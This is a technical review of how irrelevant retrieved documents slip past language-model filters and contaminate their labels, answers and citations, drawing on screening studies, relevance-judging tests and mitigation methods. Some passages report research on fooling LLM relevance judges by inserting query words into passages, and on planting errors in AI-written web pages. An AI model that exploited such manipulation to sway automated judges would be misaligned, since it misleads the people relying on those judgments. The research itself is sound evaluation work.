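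Let *p* be the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant. The model's true positive rate, *t*, is the share of the relevant documents that it accepts, and its false positive rate, *f*, is the share of the irrelevant ones that it wrongly accepts. Out of *N* documents, it accepts *Npt* relevant ones and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* irrelevant ones, so the irrelevant share of everything it accepts is

(1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*)

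This contaminated share is 1 minus the precision of the accepted set. The table gives it for 1,000 documents and a model with *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05.

| | Half relevant (*p* = 0.5) | One in twenty relevant (*p* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents accepted | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Irrelevant documents accepted | 25 of 500 | 47.5 of 950 |
| Contaminated share | 5.3% | 51.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 94.8% |

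In both columns, the model correctly judges 90% of relevant documents and 95% of irrelevant ones. The second search returns more irrelevant documents, so the contaminated share rises from about 5% to about 51%. Overall accuracy also rises, because the model is better at judging irrelevant documents, so a builder who tracked only accuracy would think the filter had improved.

The number of irrelevant documents accepted for each relevant one is ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*f*/*t*). At *p* = 0.05, the search returns 19 irrelevant documents for every relevant one. To hold the contaminated share to 10%, the model can accept only one irrelevant document for every nine relevant ones it accepts. With *t* = 0.90, *f* can therefore be at most 0.90/(19 × 9) = 0.0053, so the model can accept only about 0.5% of the irrelevant documents. Accepting more of the relevant documents hardly helps. With *f* still at 5%,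 a model that accepted every relevant document would have a contaminated share of 49%.

A false positive rate of 0.5% is also hard to verify. A model with exactly that rate has a 5% chance of judging 600 irrelevant documents without an error (0.995^600 = 0.049). A builder would therefore need about 600 correct rejections in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

### Screening abstracts for medical reviews

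A systematic review collects every study that meets set criteria on a medical question. Reviewers search databases broadly, then read the titles and abstracts of hundreds or thousands of records, most of which don't qualify. Several groups have tested language models on this screening.

In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases as an alternative*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) searched a month of medical publications for "diabetes". They asked GPT-4o-mini to accept reports of randomized trials and reject everything else. Two people independently labeled the same records.

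| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the model | 210 | 870 | 1,080 |
| Rejected by the model | 0 | 5,297 | 5,297 |
| Total | 210 | 6,167 | 6,377 |

Here *p* is 210/6,377 = 0.033, *t* is 1 and *f* is 870/6,167 = 0.141. The formula gives (0.967 × 0.141) / (0.967 × 0.141 + 0.033 × 1) = 0.81, which matches the table (870 of 1,080). The model missed no trials and was right about 86% of the records, but about four out of five records it accepted were irrelevant. It did better than the standard keyword filter for trials, which missed one trial and accepted 2,197 records, 90% of them irrelevant.

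The contaminated share can also be lowest where the model makes the most errors. Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues tested three models on five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026). The table shows percentages for Gemini 2.0 Flash, calculated from their counts.

| Subject of the review | Relevant records | False positive rate | Accuracy | Contaminated share |
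|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernia prevention | 0.5 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 85 |
| Statins | 1.0 | 3.7 | 96.4 | 78 |
| Antivirals after kidney transplants | 0.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 94 |
| Osteoporotic fractures | 7.7 | 16.5 | 84.8 | 66 |
| Cost of heart failure drugs | 18.6 | 19.9 | 83.8 | 46 |

Gemini had its highest false positive rate and its lowest accuracy on the heart failure review. But a smaller share of the records it accepted were irrelevant than in any other review, because far more of the heart failure records were relevant to begin with.

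A test on a set with many relevant records can be a poor guide to real use, where relevant records may be much rarer. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, first ran GPT-4o on 800 records, about a third of them relevant. They then used the same prompt on the full search results for 23 reviews, where only 271 of 119,695 records were relevant. The false positive rate fell from 10.4% to 5.1% and accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, but the share of accepted records that were irrelevant rose from 18% to 96%.

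Not all of these false positives are clear mistakes. Sanghera and colleagues count a record as relevant only if the original reviewers included the study in the finished review, but the model had only the title and abstract. By that standard, more than three-quarters of the records that human reviewers passed at the abstract stage were also irrelevant.

The prompts often favor acceptance, too, because reviewers would rather read an extra article than miss a study. Looareesuwan and colleagues told the models to accept a record unless its abstract clearly failed one of the criteria. Llama 3.1 accepted a study of hernias in rodents for a review of human patients, on the grounds that it might offer insights relevant to humans.

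### What leads a model to accept an irrelevant document?

Search researchers also use language models to judge which documents are relevant to a set of test queries. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) had nine models label 4,222 passages, a third of which human judges had called relevant. The published precision and the share of passages labeled relevant imply that GPT-4, given a short prompt, accepted about 35% of the irrelevant passages. With a longer prompt that also asked for an explanation, it accepted about 15% of them, but it also accepted fewer of the relevant passages, 64% instead of 90%.

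Irrelevant passages that GPT-4 labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it labelled irrelevant. To test whether the query's words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues inserted queries into passages of random words. With the short prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these nonsense passages "perfectly relevant". GPT-4o made this mistake much less often.

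In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found that matching query words were only weakly linked to false positives in Llama 3.1 8B. For irrelevant Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100, they compared how well each article's words matched the query with the probability of relevance that Llama gave it. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.28 on two sets of queries.

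The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Articles that rank near the top usually share many words with the query, so a correlation among them may understate the effect of those words. Inserting the words is a more direct test, but Alaofi and colleagues ran it on other models.

Later insertion tests suggest that the effect depends on the model. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. When the sentence was just the query, such as "do goldfish grow", Gemma 3 4B rated most passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B were fairly resistant. When the sentence only listed the query's words as an example of a group of words, Qwen3 8B still rated most passages irrelevant, but Gemma often raised its rating.

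Yu and colleagues also found that, on yes-or-no judgments, every model's average confidence was above 95% for both right and wrong answers. Accepting only the documents that a model is most confident about is therefore unlikely to remove many false positives.

### Are stronger models stricter?

Saha and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted far fewer of the top-ranked irrelevant articles than Llama 3.1 8B did, but missed many more of the relevant ones. They conclude that more capable models are more conservative, though three models are too few to establish this.

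Newer models differ just as much. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three on 165 records about preventing infections after joint replacement. The table compares results from these studies, in percent. The last column shows the calculated contaminated share if only 5% of the documents were relevant.

| Model | Test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Contaminated share at *p* = 0.05 |
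|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | Alaofi and colleagues, short prompt | 99 | 76 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | same | 90 | 35 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | same | 67 | 15 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Saha and colleagues, 2009 queries | 90 | 70 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | same | 61 | 22 | 87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | same | 57 | 19 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | Shin and colleagues | 90 | 19 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | same | 46 | 4 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Pro | same | 58 | 1 | 25 |

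A stricter judge helps only if it reduces the false positive rate by a larger proportion than the true positive rate. GPT-4o-mini had less than a third of Llama's false positive rate, but it also accepted far fewer of the relevant articles, so its contaminated share would still be 87%.

GPT-5 Pro is the only model in the table with a false positive rate close to 0.5%, but it missed 42% of the relevant records. Its false positive rate is also very uncertain because the test had only 139 irrelevant records. GPT-5 Pro wrongly accepted one of them in one run and two in the other.

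Other screening studies report a similarly wide range of false positive rates, so a builder can't assume a typical value. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* reports rates from 3% for GPT-4o to 20% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports an average of 63% for Llama and Mistral models across 515 prompts.

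The rate also depends on a document's rank. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, Llama's rate for irrelevant articles ranked between 700 and 800 was 52% instead of 70%, and GPT-4o-mini's was 10% instead of 19%. A rate measured on randomly chosen irrelevant documents would therefore probably be lower than the rate for the top results that a retriever passes on.

A fuller description of what counts as relevant can improve the judgments. In *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, Llama 3.1 8B filtered the retrieved documents, and the ones it accepted supplied extra search terms. This filtering raised a measure of ranking quality from 0.159 to 0.172 on a collection of web pages. The score rose to 0.212 when the model was also given a written description of the information needed. A perfect filter would have reached 0.283.

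### When one accepted document decides the label

Some systems turn the separate judgments into a single label. A fact-checker might label a claim "supported" as soon as the model accepts one passage as proof. Suppose it retrieves *n* passages for the false claim that the Calder Street pool closed for good, and none of them proves the claim. The model rejects each passage with probability 1 − *f*. If its errors are independent, it rejects all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of a wrong label is

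1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the false positive rate *f* is 2%, the chance of error is 18% with 10 passages, 64% with 50 and 87% with 100. Keeping it to 5% with 50 passages would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%. With 50 passages and a 2% rate, requiring two accepted passages instead of one would lower the chance of error from 64% to 26%, but the system could then miss true claims that only one passage supports.

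Errors are seldom independent, though. The model may accept many irrelevant passages for a vaguely worded claim and almost none for a precise one. Suppose *f* is 15.5% for a tenth of the claims and 0.5% for the rest, which averages 2%. With 50 passages per claim, nearly all the claims in the first group get a wrong label, but only 22% of the others do. The overall error rate is 30%, less than half of what the formula gives when *f* is 2% for every claim.

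When errors cluster in this way, the formula overstates the share of items that go wrong. In the extreme case, where the model accepts either all 50 passages or none, only 2% of items go wrong. The formula would understate the share if one false acceptance made others less likely, but there is little reason to expect that when each passage has its own prompt. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of false positives, so it doesn't affect the contaminated share across a large set of items.

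The five medical reviews show the effect of clustering with real rates. Gemini's false positive rate averaged 10.5% across the reviews and ranged from 2.5% to 19.9%. At the average rate, the formula gives a 67% chance of falsely accepting at least one of ten irrelevant records. Applying the formula to each review separately and averaging the results gives 58%.

### When two models make the same mistake

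Correlated errors have the opposite effect when a builder adds a second model and keeps only the documents that both models accept. In the full test by Sanghera and colleagues, the false positive rate was 5.1% for GPT-4o and 1.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 0.09% of irrelevant records. They both accepted 1.4%, about 16 times as many. With independent errors, the contaminated share would have been about 34%, but it was 89%.

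Some of these shared errors probably come from abstracts that look eligible until someone reads the full article. A second model reading the same abstract can't be expected to catch them. But models also share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

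Even so, requiring models to agree can remove many false positives. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, had three models screen 2,499 abstracts. When the majority decided, 42% of the accepted abstracts were irrelevant. This fell to 16% when the system used only unanimous decisions, but the models disagreed on 18% of the abstracts, which people then had to judge. Part of the improvement comes from leaving out these abstracts, which are probably harder to classify.

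Judging by the published rates, about one in ten of those abstracts was relevant. In the full search results that Sanghera and colleagues used, about one record in 440 was relevant. If the unanimous decisions had the same error rates on those results (*t* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.02), around 90% of the accepted records would be irrelevant.

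## How is the spread of irrelevant sources into the output measured?

A classifier can give the right label for a reason that comes from an irrelevant document. Suppose a fact-checking model correctly labels a claim about the Calder Street pool as false, but explains that the pool reopened in June 2019, a date from a passage about the Mill Lane pool. An accuracy test counts this as a success, even though the explanation would need a correction if it were published.

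Output contamination is the share of an output's claims, citations or accepted documents that comes from sources the model should not have used. For a filter that judges documents one at a time, it is the share of accepted documents that are irrelevant. The other measures come from question answering and long research reports, and most of them work only for classifiers that write out their reasons.

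### Tracing wrong claims to documents

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, use a language model to split an answer into single claims. The model then checks which claims the reference answer supports and which ones each retrieved passage supports. A passage counts as relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference answer. A claim counts as wrong if the reference answer doesn't support it. Each of these shares is out of all the claims in the answer:

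- relevant noise sensitivity: wrong claims that a relevant passage supports
- irrelevant noise sensitivity: wrong claims that an irrelevant passage supports
- hallucination: wrong claims that no retrieved passage supports

Suppose the reference answer is that the pool closed in autumn 2021 for roof repairs and reopened in the spring. The fact-checker's explanation makes five claims:

| Claim | In the reference answer? | Passage that supports it | Counts as |
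|---|---|---|---|
| The pool closed in autumn 2021 for roof repairs | Yes | Repair notice | Correct |
| It reopened in the spring | Yes | Repair notice | Correct |
| The repairs cost £400,000 | No | Repair notice | Relevant noise |
| The pool has six lanes | No | History of the pool | Irrelevant noise |
| The council plans a second pool | No | None | Hallucination |

Each of the three measures is 1/5, or 20%. The claim that the pool has six lanes is true, but it counts as wrong because it isn't in the reference answer. The measures therefore count true but unnecessary statements along with false ones.

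Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions, with 20 passages per question. Irrelevant noise sensitivity was 3.5 to 6.1%, compared with 26 to 37% for relevant noise sensitivity. The number of relevant passages only partly explains the gap. In the best system, about 12 of the 20 passages were relevant, and each accounted for roughly five times as many wrong claims as an irrelevant one. Ru and colleagues suggest that models rely on all of a relevant passage, including the parts that don't help.

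The figure for irrelevant passages may be somewhat too low. Under the published formulas, a wrong claim supported by both relevant and irrelevant passages would count twice. But the three shares and the share of correct claims add up to about 100% in every system, so either double counting must be rare or the program must assign each such claim to one category. If it assigns them to relevant noise, the figure leaves out some of the influence of irrelevant passages.

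### Legal questions and an unreliable checker

In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) applied the same measures to 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (in English) and Luxembourg's civil code (in French). They tested eight systems, each pairing one of two retrievers, the word-matching BM25 or the dense E5, with one of four language models. Relevant noise was higher than irrelevant noise in all 16 combinations of system and language, but irrelevant noise reached 14.5%. The table shows six of the combinations, in percent.

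| System | Language | Relevant passages | Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | English | 70.3 | 47.5 | 1.4 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | English | 53.7 | 26.2 | 8.6 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | French | 31.8 | 28.7 | 3.7 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | French | 23.8 | 20.2 | 10.3 |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | French | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | French | 29.7 | 23.7 | 12.5 |

With GPT-5, irrelevant noise was higher with E5 than with BM25 in both languages. E5 may have returned more convincing distractors. It also found less of the evidence, which may have made the model rely more on unhelpful passages.

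Some of these figures aren't comparable. The retriever's recall can't depend on which model later reads the passages, but BM25's recall on the French questions was 65% in the runs with Llama and Mixtral and 91% in those with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Something else must have differed between the runs, such as the passages retrieved or the behaviour of the claim checker. Llama's high irrelevant noise with BM25 may therefore be weak evidence about Llama itself.

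Das and colleagues also compared the checker's verdicts with those of a legal expert. About 98% of the claims were valid when a program split the answers into claims. The checker performed much worse, especially on claims that contradict the law. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 4.4% for contradictions in English and 28.1% in French, though there were only 7 such claims in English and 24 in French.

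Mistakes about which claims have support matter more here, because the noise measures don't use the contradiction label. In English, the checker missed 27% of the supported claims. Its published precision and recall also imply that it found support for about a quarter of the unsupported claims, and the French figures give a similar result.

These errors could easily produce an irrelevant noise figure of a few percent. RAGChecker tests every claim against every passage, so small error rates add up, as they do when a model judges documents separately. If the checker wrongly found support in 1% of irrelevant passages, seven such passages could make up to 7% of unsupported claims appear supported. Ru and colleagues found that their scores matched human preferences more closely than rival measures did, but that test covered overall correctness and completeness, not the noise measures.

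### Right with gold evidence, wrong with the mixture

In *MIRAGE*, Park, Moon and colleagues (2025) ask each question with a single gold passage, then with a mixture of gold and irrelevant passages, so they don't need to check claims. Noise vulnerability is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with the gold passage alone but wrongly with the mixture. It resembles the share of negative flips, except that the baseline is the gold passage instead of no documents.

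Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly with gold evidence. Mixing in irrelevant documents turns 80 of those answers wrong and corrects 30 of the other 100. Noise vulnerability is 80/1,000, or 8%, although accuracy falls by only 5 points, from 90% to 85%.

In the test with a fixed set of five passages, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.1% with gold evidence to 87.5% with the mixture, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 83.0% to 74.2%. The models' noise vulnerability must therefore have been at least 3.7% and 8.8%, respectively. The exact figures depend on how many answers the mixture corrected.

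Park and colleagues mainly report noise vulnerability with passages from a live retriever, which makes it hard to interpret. GPT-4o's noise vulnerability was 15.4% with only the top passage from the best retriever and 10.6% with the top five. It fell even though the prompt held more irrelevant text, because the retriever's recall rose from 72% to 96%. A prompt with one passage cannot contain both the gold passage and irrelevant ones, so the 15.4% must come largely from missing evidence. The name "noise vulnerability" is accurate only when the gold passage is always present, as it was in the fixed set.

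Even then, noise vulnerability doesn't identify which of the added passages changed the outcome. It also doesn't detect when a fact-checker gives the right label but cites passages from the wrong pool.

### From the pool to the prompt to the citations

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, count contaminated documents at three stages:

- pool contamination rate: their share of all the documents available to the search
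- exposure contamination rate: their share of the top ten results
- citation contamination rate: their share of the documents that the answer cites

The reported rate cannot be the share of all contaminated documents that reach the top ten, though the paper's wording also allows that reading. At most ten of the 20 contaminated documents can fit there, so that share could never exceed 50%, but the reported rate reaches 81%.

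For example, if 20 of 30 documents are contaminated, the pool rate is 67%. If two contaminated documents reach the top ten, the exposure rate is 20%. If the answer cites four documents and one is contaminated, the citation rate is 25%.

The contaminated documents in this study are AI-generated pages, not irrelevant ones. For each of 1,000 search queries, the researchers started with ten web pages and added 20 AI-generated pages one at a time. In the first scenario, a model wrote polished articles based on the original pages. In the second, it wrote engaging articles and replaced facts in them with plausible errors. The table gives the results in percent when BM25 ranked the pages.

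| | Polished articles | Articles with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contamination | 67 | 67 |
| Exposure contamination | 81 | 19 |
| Citation contamination | 87 | 0.5 |
| Answer accuracy, before → after | 68.2 → 67.7 | 68.2 → 65.6 |

The same pool rate led to a citation rate of 87% in one scenario and 0.5% in the other, while accuracy hardly changed in either. Accuracy alone would not have shown that most citations in the first scenario had changed source. The polished articles did little harm because 67% of them were factually correct, compared with 52% of the original pages.

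Yu and colleagues conclude that the planted errors reduced accuracy, but the evidence is weak. The drop of 2.6 points is barely larger than the variation in accuracy when a language model ranked the pages instead. That model kept nearly all the error-filled articles out of the top ten, yet accuracy still varied between 66.6% and 69.0% as the pool changed. If the drop is real, the articles influenced answers that almost never cited them.

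The same method works for irrelevant documents, but the percentages don't apply to them. A builder who can label documents as irrelevant can count them at the same three stages, and the exposure rate is then the noise ratio. Comparing this ratio with the citation rate shows whether the model cites irrelevant documents less often than expected from their share of the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, replaced one of five passages with a random one retrieved for a different question. Four models built on Qwen2.5 7B cited the random passage for only 17 of 7,625 claims (0.2%).

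However, a few matching words can lead a model to cite a different passage. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited, and kept the cited passage in the prompt. The base model then cited the altered passage for 2 to 11% of claims when the passage was random, and for 3 to 15% when it came from the search for that question. In one case, adding "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot of a Batman cartoon made the model cite the plot instead of an article about the actor. The added words arguably make the cartoon passage somewhat relevant to the claim, but it is still a much worse source.

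In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found higher rates with the larger model Command R+, 12% for random passages and 57% for relevant passages that the model hadn't cited. They also propose a test to check that irrelevant documents that leave the answer unchanged leave its citations unchanged too.

### Citations that don't support the claim

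Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the claim attached to it. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces both measures to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark. Suppose a fact-checker's explanation makes five claims that need citations and gives six citations. Three of the citations support their claims, and each of these supports a different claim. Precision is 3/6, or 50%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%.

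The definition of support varies. The instructions for measuring precision in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) require only that the cited text support some key points of the claim. They describe text that fails this test as almost unrelated, so a distractor could pass.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured whether cited pages were on the right topic separately from whether they supported the claims. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then used a language model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 81 to 96% of the citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77% led to one that supported the claim. GPT-5.4 scored 94% on topic and 48% on support. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest scores on both, 96% and 77%.

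As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The pages were still on topic at least 92% of the time. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline in support to information overload.

The scoring may explain some of it. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If more searching leads to longer passages between citations, a cited page could fail the test for sentences the model never meant it to support. The judge also gives no credit when it is uncertain.

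An earlier benchmark found much higher citation accuracy, at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The same paper found that 3 to 13% of the web addresses in such reports are fabricated, which can make citations look better supported than they are. If a test leaves out 10% of the citations because their pages don't exist and finds support for 80% of the rest, only 72% of all citations have support.

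Low precision doesn't prove that irrelevant documents influenced the text, because a model may take a claim from a good source and then attach the wrong citation or lose the citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) study research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. They check each sentence against the material that its agent received, and distinguish unsupported statements from three kinds of citation error. One kind is relying on notes that carried no citation, which hides the original source from anyone who reads only the report. The method relies on a fallible judge, which agreed with human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

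### Influence that leaves no trace

A model can also cite a document it didn't use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it must have answered from memory. This happened for 1.2 to 15.7% of the claims tested, depending on the model. The four larger models still gave a citation for 89 to 100% of these claims.

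A standard program for checking whether a citation supports a claim did no better than chance at picking out these claims. In the model that Abbas and colleagues examined most closely, none of the 35 cited passages contained the date in the model's answer, so a better checker should have detected the mismatch. They argue that such checks must fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, which may be true of ordinary documents but doesn't explain this result.

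An irrelevant document can leave even less evidence, because it may shift a label's probability without contributing a word to the explanation. A leave-one-out test can detect this. *Jevidence* (2026), which studies models that choose from fixed options, gives the score for document *i* as

*d*ᵢ = *p*(label | all documents) − *p*(label | all documents except *i*)

where the label is the one the model chose with all the documents present. Suppose the probability of FALSE is 0.80 with three documents. It falls to 0.45 without the repair notice and to 0.70 without the history of the pool, and stays at 0.80 without the puffin passage. The scores are 0.35, 0.10 and 0. Irrelevant documents therefore account for 0.10/0.45, or 22%, of the positive influence on the label. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) does much the same for written answers, using the drop in the probability of the text that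 the model wrote.

Leave-one-out can give two passages a score of zero when both contain the same misleading detail, because removing either one may not change the output. Documents that make the chosen label less likely get negative scores, so a total of only the positive scores leaves out their influence. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, leave-one-out also separated memory from retrieved text only weakly, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

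| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Written claims, a reference answer, the retrieved passages and a reliable claim checker | Correct claims that rest on irrelevant passages, and influence on the label alone |
| Noise vulnerability | Known answers, gold passages and two runs per item | Right labels with wrong reasons, and which passage did the harm |
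| Pool, exposure and citation contamination | A label for every document, and citations for the last stage | Uncited influence, and whether a cited document supports the claim |
| Citation precision | Citations and access to the cited text | Uncited influence, and whether the model used the source |
| Leave-one-out influence | Output probabilities and one extra run per document | Passages that duplicate one another |

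A safety filter that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" produces no claims or citations to check, so its owner can use only noise vulnerability, the first two contamination rates and leave-one-out. With ten documents per message, leave-one-out takes 11 runs per message, which is practical for an audit of a few hundred messages but probably not for every message in live use.

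## What reduces the loss?

Developers can retrieve less, filter the documents, change the prompt, train the model or change how it processes the documents. Each approach has raised accuracy in some tests, but none reliably removes the whole loss. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, often with small models and with irrelevant documents that researchers added themselves. Only a few tests use fixed answer options, as a classifier does.

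### Searching only when needed

With selective retrieval, a system skips the search when the model seems likely to answer correctly without it. This avoids irrelevant documents but also loses evidence whenever that prediction is wrong. Selective retrieval helped the untrained model in the disaster-message tests.

Searching only when the model seems to need help did badly in *ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on three sets of questions that need several facts. One method, SKR, predicts in advance whether the model knows the answer, and another, DRAGIN, searches when the model becomes uncertain while writing. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, as graded by GPT-5.

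| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 21.9 | 18.7 |
| SKR | 20.7 | 26.2 |
| DRAGIN | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| Always search | 38.9 | 41.9 |

Searching for every question beat the selective methods by 12 to 18 points. These small models could answer only about a fifth of the questions from memory, so skipping a search rarely helped.

A builder can check in advance whether skipping the search on confident claims would improve accuracy. Suppose a fact-checking model is confident about 400 of 1,000 claims. If it labels 360 of those 400 correctly without documents and 340 with documents, skipping the search for them adds 20 correct labels. If it is overconfident and labels only 300 correctly without documents, skipping the search loses 40 correct labels.

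ARMOR, a training method described below, builds this trade-off into its rewards. If the model would answer wrongly without searching, the reward is 1 for searching and −1 for not searching. If it would answer correctly without searching, the reward is −0.5 for searching and 0.5 for not searching. When the model has a probability *p* of being right without searching, the average reward is 1 − 1.5*p* for searching and 1.5*p* − 1 for not searching. Skipping the search is therefore better only when *p* is above two-thirds.

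Retrieving fewer documents is simpler, but its effect depends on the system. In *SEEDS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on six sets of questions. With a single search, it answered 32.5% of questions correctly from three documents and 33.7% from ten. When it could search repeatedly, it answered 37.5% correctly with three documents per search and 35.3% with ten. Letting the model choose how many of the top results to read gave 36.9%, no better than always reading three.

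### Previewing documents before reading them

The SEEDS system lets the model choose which documents to read as well as how many. Each search returns ten candidates, and the model first sees each one's title and the passage that shares the most words with the query. It can then open any of them, or none. Accuracy rose to 41.6%, and the model read 3.1 full documents per question instead of 7.7.

The previews cancel out the saving in text when documents are short. Opening fewer passages saved about 740 tokens per question, but ten previews of about 60 tokens in each of two searches add about 1,200. The previews are more likely to save text overall on the web, where SEEDS cut the number of full pages read from 28 to 8 per question.

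To test the filter, Liu and colleagues replaced 30, 50 or 80% of the candidates that lacked the answer with distractors from further down the ranking. The model opened only 6.4 to 7.5% of these distractors. Its accuracy rose slightly, reaching 42.9% when 80% were replaced.

That rise suggests that the added distractors were easier to handle than the documents they replaced. A version with no filter, which read all ten documents in full, also improved, from 35.3% to 36.9%. The model might therefore open more than 8% of the distractors that a retriever ranks near the top.

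A model that opens fewer than 8% of distractors still reads some of them. If eight of the ten candidates lack the answer and 80% of those eight are added distractors, each search returns about six distractors. At a rate of 7.3%, the model would open about one distractor per question over two searches, out of only about three documents it reads in total. This matters because removing only some of the distractors from a long prompt may recover little of the lost accuracy.

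SEEDS also helped less when the rest of the system was stronger. Search-o1, another research system, extracts the useful information from each document before reasoning further. Adding SEEDS to Search-o1 raised QwQ-32B's average from 42.5% to 43.3%. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, accuracy rose by 1.0 and 1.2 points on two sets of questions, stayed the same on a third and fell by 1.4 points on a fourth.

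A fact-checker could use previews in the same way, but it might miss evidence outside the preview. Like the relevance check in Corrective RAG, previews can't be expected to keep out misleading documents.

### Is there a limit to filtering?

In *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that small filters can't remove all irrelevant text. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" The word "exhausted" is relevant because it describes Bob and the question asks how Bob feels. Judging its relevance takes at least three pieces of information, but attention compares tokens only in pairs.

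The proof starts from a known result about communication. Two people each hold a list of *n* yes-or-no values and want to know whether any position has a "yes" in both lists. In the worst case, they must exchange at least *n* bits. A one-layer model that could judge relevance from three tokens could also solve this problem, so it must be able to carry enough information. Ignoring a constant factor, this requires

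*m* × *p* × *H* ≥ *n* × *b* / log log *n*

where *m* is the number of values that represent each token, *p* is the number of bits per value, *H* is the number of attention heads, and *b* is the number of bits needed to describe what makes a token relevant.

This limit is probably too weak to rule out a practical filter. For a small model with 768 values per token, 32 bits per value and 12 heads, the left side is about 295,000. For an input of 500 tokens, the right side is at most a few hundred times *b*, so the theorem would exclude this model only if *b* were above roughly 1,000 bits. Liu and colleagues give no estimate of *b*.

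The theorem also covers only one-layer models, while real filters usually have several layers. For deeper models, the paper relies on a conjecture that some aspect of the model's size must grow as a power of the input's length. Both the theorem and the conjecture are about filters that are right on every possible input, but a filter that makes some mistakes can still be useful if it accepts few enough irrelevant documents.

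Liu and colleagues conclude that some irrelevant text will get through a filter, but they don't measure any filter's errors. Experiments give the conclusion better support. SEEDS opened some distractors even with a 32-billion-parameter model, and *The Distracting Effect* found that reranking left more distracting passages at the top. Neither result establishes a limit on how well filters could work.

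### Changing the prompt

Putting the question before the documents is a simple way to reduce the loss. Each token in a language model can draw only on earlier tokens, so when the question comes last, the model processes the documents without access to the question. Liu and colleagues tested both orders with six models and five sets of questions, using gold documents mixed with three distractors. Putting the question first raised accuracy in 27 of 30 comparisons. The average gain was 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

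They didn't compare the two orders without distractors, so the gain may have little to do with irrelevant text. Still, putting the claim or message first is easy for a builder to test.

Instructions gave less consistent results in NoisyBench, the collection of 11 tests by Lee and colleagues. They tried a prompt designed to help models find relevant material in a long context, and tested it on three models with three kinds of irrelevant text. The average score rose in five of the nine combinations and fell in four.

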